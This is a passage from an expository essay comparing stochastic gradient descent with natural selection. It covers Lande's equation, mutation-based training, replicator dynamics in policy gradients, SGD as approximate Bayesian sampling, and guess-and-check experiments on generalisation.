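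Selection also reduces the variance it depends on. If the population starts with a variance of 0.1 and there is no mutation, after twenty generations its average is 2.4 and its variance has fallen to 0.02. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 reaches 2.97 in twenty steps. To keep the variance at 0.1, mutation would have to add about 0.017 every generation. The learning rate doesn't shrink this way because the trainer sets it.

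Gradient descent and selection also differ when individuals have several traits, because the response to selection depends on the existing variation in the population as well as on the slope of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on a parameter a but not on another parameter b. Gradient descent doesn't change b, because the slope of the loss with respect to b is zero. In a population where individuals with a high a also tend to have a high b, selection for high a raises b as well. If the covariance of the two is half the variance of a, then b rises half as fast as a.

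### A single network that mutates

Lande's equation describes populations, but a similar result holds for a single network whose parameters mutate at random. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure that adds an independent random number with variance σ² to each parameter. The procedure keeps this mutation if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises, it keeps the mutation with probability exp(−β × rise), where a larger β makes the rule stricter, and otherwise restores the old parameters.

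Suppose w is 0, β is 1, and mutations of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally likely. The computer always keeps +0.01, because it lowers the loss. A mutation of −0.01 raises the loss from 9 to 9.0601, so the computer keeps it with a probability of about 0.942. On average, w moves up by half of 0.01 − 0.00942, or about 0.00029. Whitelam and colleagues proved that as mutations become smaller, the average movement approaches a gradient step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Here, that step would be 0.0003. Each mutation the computer keeps moves w up or down more than thirty times as far, so the gradient appears only over many steps.

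They also analysed the strict version, in which the computer never keeps a mutation that raises the loss. On average, w then moves against the gradient, but the length of each step no longer depends on how steep the loss is. This is almost exactly the procedure that would meet Campbell's definition of selection with a single w, so a process that Campbell would count as selection can descend the gradient on average without a population.

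The researchers tested the strict version on a network with 90 parameters that learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. The average of 100 runs also matched gradient descent for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. When the computer sometimes kept harmful mutations, single runs looked little like gradient descent, though the average of 1,000 runs still roughly followed it. With larger mutations, training eventually stopped matching gradient descent, but the networks could still learn.

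These procedures approximate gradient descent with noise, which is not quite the same as SGD. SGD's noise comes from the choice of batch, and it links parameters that a mutation would change separately. In a model whose output is (a + b) times its input, for example, the slopes for a and b are identical on every batch, so SGD always changes both by the same amount and their difference never changes. Independent mutations do change that difference, and because it has no effect on the loss, it drifts at random throughout training. Batch noise also disappears if a network fits every example perfectly, because every batch then has a gradient of zero.

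Random mutation and selection follow the gradient under very few assumptions. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, the loss near the current network is almost linear, and only its slope distinguishes one direction from another. Any selection rule that favors lower loss will then move against the gradient on average. For example, a parent could compete with one mutated offspring, and the fitter of the two would be more likely to survive. The details of this competition affect how far the lineage moves, but not its average direction. The match in direction therefore reveals little about natural selection in particular. In nature, mutations aren't equally likely in all directions, and what counts as fit changes with the environment and the other organisms in it.

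### The cost of finding the gradient by trial

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, gives another proof, which also reproduces the batch noise. It starts from a model of adaptation that the geneticists John Gillespie and Allen Orr developed, in which selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation has time to spread through the population according to its own effect on fitness. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes to a network, computes the loss of each changed version, and adopts the best. If it uses the same batch as SGD, the adopted change converges to the SGD step as the number of trials grows without limit and the permitted size of the change shrinks to zero.

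Here the computer does run the neighbours, which makes literal the idea that a gradient step picks the best of infinitely many. However, no computer can run enough of them to come close to the limit. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. The chance is one in six with two parameters, about one in 3,500 with ten, and about one in 10³¹ with 100.

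Even so, a version that made only 20 trials per step trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. The algorithm didn't need to find the gradient, because many other directions also lower the loss, including about half of all random directions in an untrained network. SGD's own steps also vary in direction. For the same partly trained network, the most common angle between steps computed from different batches of four images was around 80 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that selection among a few random changes can train a small network, but it doesn't show that selection takes the same steps as SGD.

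SGD gets its direction without such trials. The standard method for computing the gradient, backpropagation, runs the network once and then works backwards through its formula with the chain rule from calculus, which gives the slopes of all the parameters in one backward pass. Measuring the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take a separate run for each parameter, or billions of runs per step for a large language model.

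Random mutation doesn't require measuring each slope, but most of its movement is wasted. In the strict procedure that Whitelam and colleagues analysed, the average progress per mutation is about 0.4σ regardless of the number of parameters, while the length of a mutation grows with the square root of that number. A typical mutation of their 7,489-parameter network is 87σ long, so less than half a percent of its length is progress. With a billion parameters, the fraction would be about one part in 80,000. The equations match the two processes by average path, with no limit on the number of trials the mutating network can use, so they leave out this difference.

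### Gradient steps as the path of a lineage

Grimmer accepts that Whitelam and colleagues' mathematics is sound but finds it useless for biology. Their rule for keeping harmful mutations comes from statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. Grimmer instead derives the match from population genetics, starting with a very large asexual population with small random mutations and fitness that doesn't depend on which other types are present.

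One can divide such a population into many groups, each with its own small bell curve of trait values, and follow one of them. Selection moves the group's average by approximately its variance times the slope of log fitness, which is a gradient step. Mutation then widens the group. To keep the variance small enough for the approximation, the observer picks a narrower group within it at random and follows that one instead. The random choice shifts the average a little, and this shift is genetic drift as seen from within the lineage. In the simplest case its size has to satisfy a fixed relation:

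noise variance = mutation variance − increase in learning rate

Suppose the mutation variance is 0.002. With a constant learning rate, the noise variance must also be 0.002. If the learning rate falls from 0.10 to 0.09, the noise variance must be 0.012, because the observer has to pick a narrower group. The learning rate can't rise by more than 0.002 per generation, since only mutation can widen a group.

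Grimmer concludes that SGD is a valid simulation of Darwinian evolution if one adds noise that obeys this relation. Ordinary SGD doesn't meet this condition, because its random batches represent an environment that changes between generations and don't supply the required noise. Adam, perhaps the most common optimiser in deep learning, departs from evolution in another way. Its updates include momentum from earlier gradients, so it can keep moving where the current slope is zero. Selection can't do this because it requires differences in fitness. Grimmer had to change the momentum rule to make Adam fit.

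The approximation can also require extremely small learning rates. In one test, the lineage had to climb a narrow, curved ridge. The ridge's steep sides limited the learning rate to 0.000003, while the mutation variance was 0.0001. With these values, the lineage mostly wandered at random. It reached the top with the modified version of Adam, which can take longer steps along the ridge than across it.

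Even where the simulation is accurate, the gradient step describes the change in a group's average. Grimmer also considers the extreme case in which the same population is divided into groups of one individual each. No lineage then follows the gradient. Each wanders at random, and selection appears only in how many descendants the different lineages leave. The population evolves in exactly the same way under either description. The gradient step in Grimmer's model therefore summarises the unequal reproduction of many individuals. SGD performs the calculation for the average without having those individuals.

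### Whether the same equation means the same process

Frank's version of the argument is the broadest. He writes each update as a force times a metric, plus a bias and some noise. The force is usually the slope of performance, and the metric determines how far the system moves in each direction for a given force. In natural selection, the metric is the table of variances and covariances of the traits. Gradient descent uses a constant metric, and Newton's method calculates one from the curvature of the loss. Adam includes momentum as a bias. Frank also fits Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities from evidence, into this scheme.

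Frank derives this law from notation for describing change and calls it "not an empirical hypothesis". Grimmer objects that the law can be used to classify the parts of an optimiser, but not to identify an evolutionary mechanism that would produce them or to determine whether such a mechanism is possible.

Frank's derivation also has a gap where it moves from populations to a single network. Frank lets the population's variance shrink towards zero so that the slope of the best-fitting line becomes a gradient, but without variance selection stops. To describe a network that keeps learning, the variance must be replaced with something else, such as a learning rate. The equation keeps its form, but the part that measured changes in the frequencies of variants no longer refers to frequencies. Frank acknowledges this replacement and regards the population and the single network as two interpretations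 of one mathematical structure.

That structure is too general to show what kind of process SGD is. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from earlier work on particles in physics, and their equation for a mutating network also describes the bead moving through syrup in a shaken bowl. The bead's motion is not a form of selection, so sharing the equation is not enough to make SGD one.

The equations are still useful for prediction. If two processes move the parameters in the same way, with the same noise, they produce the same networks with the same behaviour. Whitelam and colleagues make this point about generalisation, or how well a network does on new data. Any conclusion that depends only on the path of the parameters therefore applies to both processes. For instance, both can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even if a much better solution exists further away.

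Conclusions that depend on having a population don't carry over to a single network. When the environment changes, a varied population may already contain individuals that suit the new conditions, and it can adapt through selection among them. A single network has no other variants to select from, so it has to change its parameters. A proof about averages is also less informative about a single run than it may seem, which matters because developers train and release one network.

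### Selection among sampled answers

In reinforcement learning, the match with selection can be exact for any size of step. The variants in this case are the answers a model gives, and their frequencies are the probabilities with which it gives them. Biologists describe selection among fixed types with the replicator equation:

rate of change of a share = share × (fitness − average fitness)

Suppose a model answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and earns a reward of 1 for B and 0 otherwise. If reward counts as fitness, the average fitness is 0.3. The share of A then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15, and the share of B at 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21.

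The model in this example stores a separate score for each answer and makes the probability of an answer proportional to exp(score). A policy gradient method changes the scores to raise the expected reward. The plain version follows the gradient of expected reward with respect to the scores. The natural version measures step size by the change in the probabilities rather than in the scores, which makes it identical to the replicator equation.

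| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rate of change, replicator equation | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Rate of change, natural policy gradient | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Rate of change, plain policy gradient | −0.063 | +0.070 | −0.007 |

The natural version changes each score in proportion to the answer's reward minus the average reward. Adding x to a score multiplies the answer's probability by exp(x), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Each update is therefore one generation of selection in which an answer's fitness is exp(learning rate × reward). With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. Only the probabilities change while the answers stay the same, so the whole change is sorting in the Price equation.

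The plain policy gradient multiplies each change in score by the answer's current probability, which slows the spread of rare answers. If there are only two answers and the rewarded one has a probability of 0.001, that probability initially grows about 500 times more slowly than under the replicator equation. Under pure selection, two types with the same fitness keep the same ratio to each other, but the plain policy gradient can change the ratio between two answers with the same reward. In the table, A and C both earn nothing, and the replicator equation reduces both at a rate of 30% of their current probability. The plain policy gradient reduces A at 12.6% and C at 3.6%.

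A language model follows the replicator equation less closely because it has no separate score for each possible answer. All its answers depend on the same parameters, so training on an answer that raters liked can also raise the probability of an answer that no rater has seen, if the model produces the two in much the same way.

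## Trained networks as draws from a weighted set of functions

Training the same kind of network twice, with different random starting values and batches, usually produces two networks that disagree on some inputs. Training therefore has many possible results, some more probable than others, and these may be another place to look for variants. Each run alters a single network, but the functions it might have produced differ in how well they fit the data, and training makes the well-fitting ones probable. Researchers have measured some of these probabilities, and in several small experiments they are close to the probabilities from drawing networks at random and discarding those that don't fit.

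### From parameters to functions

A function here means the complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and many parameter settings can produce the same function. The smallest example is a single unit with one input x, which is either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if w × x + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, so it can compute only four functions. Suppose w and b are drawn independently at random from the same bell curve centred on zero.

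| Function | Output for x = 0 | Output for x = 1 | Parameters that give it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | b > 0 and w + b > 0 | 3/8 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | b < 0 and w + b < 0 | 3/8 |
| Copy x | 0 | 1 | b < 0 and w + b > 0 | 1/8 |
| Reverse x | 1 | 0 | b > 0 and w + b < 0 | 1/8 |

Each of the two functions that ignore the input is three times as probable as each of the two that use it, because b tends to push both outputs the same way. The unit has not been trained on any data, so this difference in probability comes entirely from its structure and from how the parameters are drawn.

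Larger networks have a much stronger preference of this kind. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven binary digits and answer 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers drew random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed, so that a list of all zeros counts as very simple and a patternless list as complex. The probabilities stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

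probability of a function ≲ 2^(−a × complexity + b)

where a and b are constants that don't depend on the function.

This alone would not make a random network likely to be simple, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In networks with moderate random weights, the two effects almost cancelled. Functions ten bits more complex are about a thousand times as numerous, but each is about a thousand times less probable. A random network was therefore about as likely to compute a function at a low level of complexity as one at a high level, whereas a function picked uniformly at random from the full list is almost certain to be complex.

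### Bayes' rule as a round of selection

The probabilities of the functions before training are called the prior. Bayes' rule revises them by multiplying each function's prior probability by how well the function fits the data, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The revised probabilities are called the posterior.

Suppose there are only three functions, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first gives a wrong answer on the training data.

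| Function | Prior | Fit to the data | Prior × fit | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

If we treat the prior as shares of a population and fit as fitness, this is one generation of selection without mutation. The average fitness is 0.4, so B and C each have a relative fitness of 2.5, and their shares grow by that factor. The replicator equation describes the same kind of change in continuous time. A less strict measure of fit, such as exp(−loss), reduces the share of a bad function without removing it. If A's fit were 0.1 instead of 0, the posterior would be about 0.13 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.22 for C.

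B was three times as probable as C before the data, and it still is afterwards, because both fit equally well. The data rule out A, but the preference for B over C comes from the prior. Real networks are usually large enough to fit their training data with a huge number of different functions. These functions differ only in their answers to new inputs, and if training follows Bayes' rule, the prior alone determines which answers are likely.

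This arithmetic also applies to cases that involve no selection. A doctor might give three diseases probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rule out the first with a blood test, and arrive at 0.75 and 0.25 for the other two. The patient had one disease all along, and the test didn't remove any disease from a population. Whether Bayes' rule describes a real filter depends on the process it is applied to.

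### How often SGD reaches each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD reaches functions with about their Bayesian posterior probabilities, even though its update uses neither Bayes' rule nor a prior over functions. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units was trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd. The researchers identified each function by its answers on 100 other images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that get every training image right.

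They estimated SGD's probabilities by training a million networks from different random starting values and counting how often each set of 100 answers came up. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data at which the network classified every training image correctly, and discarded any run that didn't reach that point within a set number of steps.

The posterior was harder to estimate because random parameters almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers approximated the network with a Gaussian process. This works because the raw outputs of a very wide network with random parameters approximately follow a joint bell curve for any group of inputs. If the loss is the squared error, an exact formula gives the Gaussian process's posterior over outputs on the test images. The researchers drew a million samples from this posterior and labeled each output "even" or "odd" by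 its sign. For cross-entropy, a more common loss for classification, they needed a further approximation, which made the comparison less precise.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely:

| | Posterior | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test images | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| Probability covered by the 913 functions found both ways | 99.96% | 97.70% |

The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. For these functions, the two estimates typically differed by less than a factor of ten. That difference is small compared with the range of probabilities, since the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰.

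Mingard and colleagues found a similar correlation for convolutional networks, which are designed for images, trained on pictures of clothing, and for a network that reads text word by word, trained on film reviews. They also found it on a small set of ionosphere measurements and with four popular variants of SGD, including Adam. They concluded that these networks generalise mainly because of the prior, and that SGD contributes little of its own.

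The experiments had to be small because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of trained networks needed. Every task had two possible answers, and no test set had more than 100 items. The researchers also couldn't measure the probability that SGD finds a function with many errors, because no training run produced one, so they could only infer that it must be very low.

### What "almost" covers

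The full title of the 2020 paper ends with "Well, almost", and one exception is batch size, which affects the trained networks but not the posterior. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error on the digits rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the largest batches lowered the error to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because they are tiny compared with the gap between a network that generalises and one that performs at chance, but for a developer, halving the error rate is a large improvement.

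The agreement also depended on the task. When the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the average error was 5.80% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions found by both methods still covered 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of the training results. The rest of the training results were functions that are improbable under the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues explain both the match and its failure by the sizes of regions in parameter space. A search from almost any starting point can easily find a function that occupies a huge region. If the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, any reasonable search will mostly end in the largest ones, and the details of the search hardly matter. Random labels make these differences smaller, so the training method can influence the result more. The argument is heuristic, and the researchers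 present it that way.

They also compare their result with a pattern in evolution. Many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. An evolutionary search tends to reach the shapes that random sequences produce most often, and RNA found in nature shows this pattern. A rare shape may never appear for selection to favour. The comparison is good, but it supports the selection view less than it seems to, because the frequent shapes prevail through the supply of variants rather than selection among them.

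### Weakening the preference for simplicity

A correlation between two sets of probabilities does not show that the prior causes good generalisation, since some other property of the networks might produce both. Mingard and colleagues therefore changed the prior in their study of seven-digit functions. With a certain activation function (the fixed nonlinear function in each unit), drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve weakens the preference for simple functions. They compared widths of 1 and 8.

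They trained both kinds of network from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse on the new inputs when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Picking at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data would do no better than chance on the new inputs.

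Even with the weaker preference, the researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions grows with complexity faster than the probability of each one falls, so these networks usually ended up with functions that were too complex, and SGD didn't correct this. The researchers also multiplied the prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and report that the product accurately predicts what SGD finds.

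This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the experimenters changed the prior and the results of training changed with it. It also limits what one can credit to SGD. If the training method had been selecting simple functions from those that fit the data, it should have been able to do so in both kinds of network.

### SGD noise as a source of posterior samples

An older argument links SGD to Bayes' rule in a different way, through the noise within a single run. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, considered SGD with a constant learning rate. Batch noise then keeps the parameters moving around an optimum, as w kept moving around 3 in the earlier example. Over a long run, they spend a stable proportion of the time near each value. Mandt and colleagues showed how to choose a learning rate that makes these proportions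 resemble a posterior over parameters:

learning rate = 2 × (batch size / dataset size) ÷ average noise variance

The noise variance is how much the slope differs from one training example to another, averaged over the parameters.

In the example with data 2 and 4 and batches of one number, each slope differs from the average slope by 2, so the variance is 4 and the formula gives a learning rate of 0.25. If all values of w are equally probable beforehand and fit is exp(−total loss), the posterior is a bell curve around 3 with a variance of 0.25. With that learning rate, each step moves w halfway to the number drawn. In the long run, w is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4, with a variance of 0.33. This variance is roughly that of the posterior, but the distribution is flat instead of bell-shaped. If the dataset contains a hundred copies of each number, the formula gives a learning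 rate of 0.0025, the two variances agree to within about 0.3%, and the long-run distribution of w is close to a bell curve.

The derivation assumes small steps, batch noise that follows a bell curve with the same spread throughout the region the parameters explore, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction there. With several parameters, a single learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Mandt and colleagues proved that rescaling each step by the inverse of the noise covariance would give exact samples under their assumptions, but this requires a table with an entry for every pair of parameters. Their examples use linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks.

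Neural networks violate the assumption that the loss is shaped like a bowl near a minimum, because the parameters can usually move in many directions there without changing the loss. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) therefore model late training as something like the slow spread of a fluid through porous rock, where some places are hard to reach. They find that, within a local region, SGD settles into a distorted version of the posterior that accounts for how accessible the parameter settings are.

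Other recent work also treats the claim as an approximation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that batch noise varies with direction and position, and that SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) models SGD as a sampler, but only for small steps, small batches and noise that changes slowly with position. Researchers who need posterior samples often use Langevin dynamics instead, which adds independent random noise to each gradient step. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) identifies this independent noise as the difference from ordinary SGD, whose batch noise has more structure.

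Batch noise can't explain the match between SGD and the posterior over functions. Training in the 2020 experiments stopped as soon as the networks fit their training images, long before the distribution of their parameters could have stabilised. Full-batch training has no batch noise, yet Geiping and colleagues used it to train networks that generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. Even if the claim of Mandt and colleagues held exactly, it would only describe one set of parameters moving around an optimum.

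### The chance of drawing a trained network

Training may give roughly the results of a filter, but a real filter would need an enormous pool of random networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random initial values would give a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, at one in 10^360,000,000. Even a pool with one network for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have only about a one in 10^359,999,920 chance of containing such a network.

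To get this number, Scherlis and Belrose started from the trained parameters and moved in a random direction until the model's predictions had changed by a small fixed amount. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the size of the surrounding region, weighted by how probable the initial values in it are. The estimate is almost certainly too low, because most of the volume of a region with millions of dimensions can lie along a few very long directions that randomly chosen ones miss. They reduced this underestimate by favouring directions in which the loss is flat. A large overestimate is very unlikely, since the chance of overestimating the probability by a factor of 10ᵐ or more is at most one in 10ᵐ.

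The figure applies to one model's particular behaviour. Many other networks would predict text equally well, so the chance of drawing any network that good must be higher, though still too small for anyone to expect to find one by drawing. A small chance is also compatible with a match to the posterior, because the posterior depends only on the ratios between probabilities. In the example with three functions, B and C could have prior probabilities of 3 in 10³⁰⁰ and 1 in 10³⁰⁰. If the data excluded everything else, their posterior probabilities would still be 0.75 and 0.25.

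Scherlis and Belrose also tested whether networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions. They trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by using a loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images while it learned the training set. By the end of training, the poisoned network's region was smaller, as one would expect if probable functions generalise better. But it had been larger for much of the run, and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose think this is because the poisoning slowed learning at first, and regions shrink as a network learns.

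They consider it "likely false" that training samples from the posterior in the strict sense. In a valley with steep and gentle sides, gradient descent removes differences quickly across the valley but slowly along it, so the final parameters are not spread out as the posterior requires. They find it more plausible that training reaches whole low-loss regions in proportion to their size, a version of the volume hypothesis. For future work, they suggest testing this directly by measuring how many starting points lead to each final behaviour.

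### Whether a match in outcomes amounts to selection

The evidence supports the claim that, for small classifiers, a random filter and SGD produce similar functions with similar probabilities. It is much weaker evidence that SGD is a filter. Suppose 100 untrained networks have the same proportions as in the earlier example, so 60 compute A, 30 compute B and 10 compute C. A filter discards the 60 that don't fit the training data and leaves 40 networks, of which 75% compute B and 25% compute C. A trainer keeps all 100. If it turns 45 of the A networks into B networks and the other 15 into C networks, the final shares are also 75% and 25%. In the Price equation, the filter's effect is entirely covariance and the trainer's effect is entirely alteration.

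Mingard and colleagues counted networks after training, so their measurements can't distinguish a filter from a trainer. We can tell which one applies from the update rule, which works like the trainer. Their own explanation, that large regions catch more starting points, doesn't involve a filter either. Similarly, rain that falls evenly on a landscape collects mostly in the lakes with the largest catchments because it runs downhill, without any drops being filtered out.

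A defender of the selection view can accept this and say that the variants are the possible functions rather than the networks. Selection is then a change in how probable the functions are, caused by how well they fit the data. Training causes such a change, and knowing the probabilities may be enough to predict what a training run will produce. Arguments about the results of training that rely on counting possible outcomes also depend only on these probabilities.

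The definition is coherent, but it counts functions that no network ever computed as variants, so it has the same problem as counting neighbouring parameter settings. It also applies to rain, since the shape of the land makes water more likely to settle in some places than in others.

Even if training is a form of selection, selection explains only part of why trained networks do well on new inputs. All functions that fit the training data perfectly have the same fitness, so selection by the data can't favour the ones that also do well on new inputs. In these experiments, the preference for those functions came mainly from the prior, which corresponds to the supply of mutations in biology.

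## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random search

Mingard and colleagues could only approximate the posterior for their training set of 10,000 images. With a much smaller training set, researchers can draw ordinary networks at random, keep those that fit, and compare them with networks trained by SGD. If SGD is equivalent to choosing at random among the networks that fit, the two groups should do equally well on new data. Several such comparisons since 2022 have given conflicting results. Gradient descent clearly does better on very small datasets, but random choice seems to come closer as the data grow.

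### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a procedure called guess and check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. The computer draws all of a network's parameters at random. If the network misclassifies any training example, the computer discards it and draws another. This is a real filter because it never alters a network. It also samples exactly from the posterior if a function's fit is 1 when it gets every training example right and 0 otherwise.

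The drawback of random search is the number of guesses it needs. If a random network had an even chance of being right on each example in a two-category task, it would fit 16 examples about once in 65,000 draws and 32 examples about once in four billion. With ten categories, fitting 30 examples would take about 10³⁰ draws. Real networks don't follow these figures exactly, because they tend to give similar inputs the same answer, but the number of draws needed still rises exponentially with the number of examples.

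On tasks small enough to try, Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check did about as well on new data as SGD. So did pattern search, a method that tries changes to the parameters and keeps those that lower the loss. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that parameter settings that generalise well fill much more of the low-loss region than settings that generalise badly. If so, almost any method that reaches the region should find settings that generalise well. SGD may still have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some fitting solutions rather than others, but this bias would matter much less. A literal filter such as guess and check could then replace SGD with little drop in accuracy, wherever the filter could finish.

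### A fairer test for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the tie to poor initial weights for SGD. In their main example, they used each method to produce 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that correctly classified all 16 training images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which adjusts the size of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

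The size of the weights affects only SGD because of how these networks classify. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs, but the larger output stays the larger one, so the network gives the same answers as before. The loss does change. If m is the amount by which the correct category's output exceeds the other one, then

loss on one example = log(1 + exp(−m))

The slope of this curve is −0.27 at m = 1 but −0.000045 at m = 10. Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network gets every training example right. SGD then practically stops, even if the boundary between the two categories runs very close to some of the examples. With smaller weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from those examples.

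Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These already fit all the training images, so a filter that removes only networks with training errors would keep them. SGD improved almost all of them on new images, and they ended up about as good as networks that SGD had trained from an ordinary start. So in this experiment, SGD doesn't end up where a random choice among fitting networks would. It moves from typical fitting networks to better ones, which must occupy a small part of the volume.

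A defender of the filter view could say that SGD filters by loss rather than by errors, and that this stricter filter would also select for a boundary far from the examples. This is hard to test because scaling up the weights of a network that already fits the examples lowers its loss without changing its answers. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the outputs by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein instead divided them by the largest measured sensitivity of the outputs to small changes in the input. With Peleg and Hein's correction, networks from a single pass of SGD and networks from guess and check had comparable losses, but the SGD networks were still more accurate at the same loss. So the stricter filter does not seem to explain the whole difference in accuracy.

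The choice of correction matters even more when measuring the effect of network size. When Peleg and Hein compared networks of different widths at the same corrected loss, wider guess-and-check networks did better under the older correction and worse under the new one. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no correction. They tested three kinds of network on pairs of digits and pairs of photo categories, with up to 32 training examples. Widening the networks clearly helped SGD but made little difference to guess and check, so Peleg and Hein credit the benefit to SGD's implicit bias. Adding layers made guess and check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, so they attribute the harm to the architecture.

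SGD didn't find the best available solutions either. Even the narrowest network could generalise well, since it did so after training on 400 examples. With only a few examples, SGD didn't reach the parameter settings that generalise this well.

### Why random networks can generalise

Guess and check ignores everything except the training examples, so it may seem surprising that it generalises at all. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that it does if a sufficiently narrow network could have produced the correct labels. Let p be the probability that a random network computes exactly the right function. Guess and check then needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p candidates. A short list contains few functions that could fit the training examples by luck. The number of examples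 that guarantees an error rate below ε, with probability 1 − δ, is

(log(1/p) + 3 × log(2/δ)) / ε

The logarithm makes this number manageable even when p is tiny.

Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no biases, each of its 1,100 weights can take four values, including zero, and a network with only three hidden units could produce all the correct labels. The large network computes the same function as the small one if three of its units copy the small network's and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 130 weights and leaves the 970 incoming weights of the unused units free. So p is at least 4⁻¹³⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸. The formula then requires about 1,900 examples for an error rate below 10% with a probability of 95%. A standard bound that counts all 1,100 weights would require about 15,000. The guessing could still take 10⁷⁸ draws.

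The simple function has an advantage because so many parameter settings produce it. This is the preference for simplicity from the previous section, in a form that allows a proof. Buzaglo and colleagues also showed that, among networks that fit the training data, the share with a high error rate on new data shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. A training method that generalises badly would then have to favour a very small set of networks. This makes SGD's good results less surprising, but it doesn't show that SGD picks networks at random, since a method could favour the small set of bad networks or an equally small set of unusually good ones.

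Most of their proofs require weights with a limited number of possible values. If weights vary continuously, a random weight is never exactly zero, so the argument about unused units no longer works as it stands. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this problem by requiring the small network to give nearly the same outputs after slight changes to its weights. Their bound on the error rate is roughly proportional to

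(width × depth of the small network) × (width × depth of the large network) / number of examples

They also proved a version for training data with some wrong labels, which the random network has to reproduce. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at about that share times the width of the large network. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound would give no guarantee for a network 100 units wide once one label in a hundred is wrong.

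### A case where random choice provably does worse

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that counts against guess and check in matrix factorisation, where a computer fills in the missing entries of a table by writing it as a product of matrices. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second row is 3, followed by a blank. If the rows are proportional, the missing entry is 6. But any number in the blank is consistent with the three known entries, so the computer's answer depends on which solution it reaches.

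The matrices act like the layers of a network, and their inner dimension acts like its width. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check generalises worse as the width increases, and that gradient descent does better in this setting. They believe this is the first proof that gradient descent is superior in a standard case. With more layers, however, guess and check generalises better.

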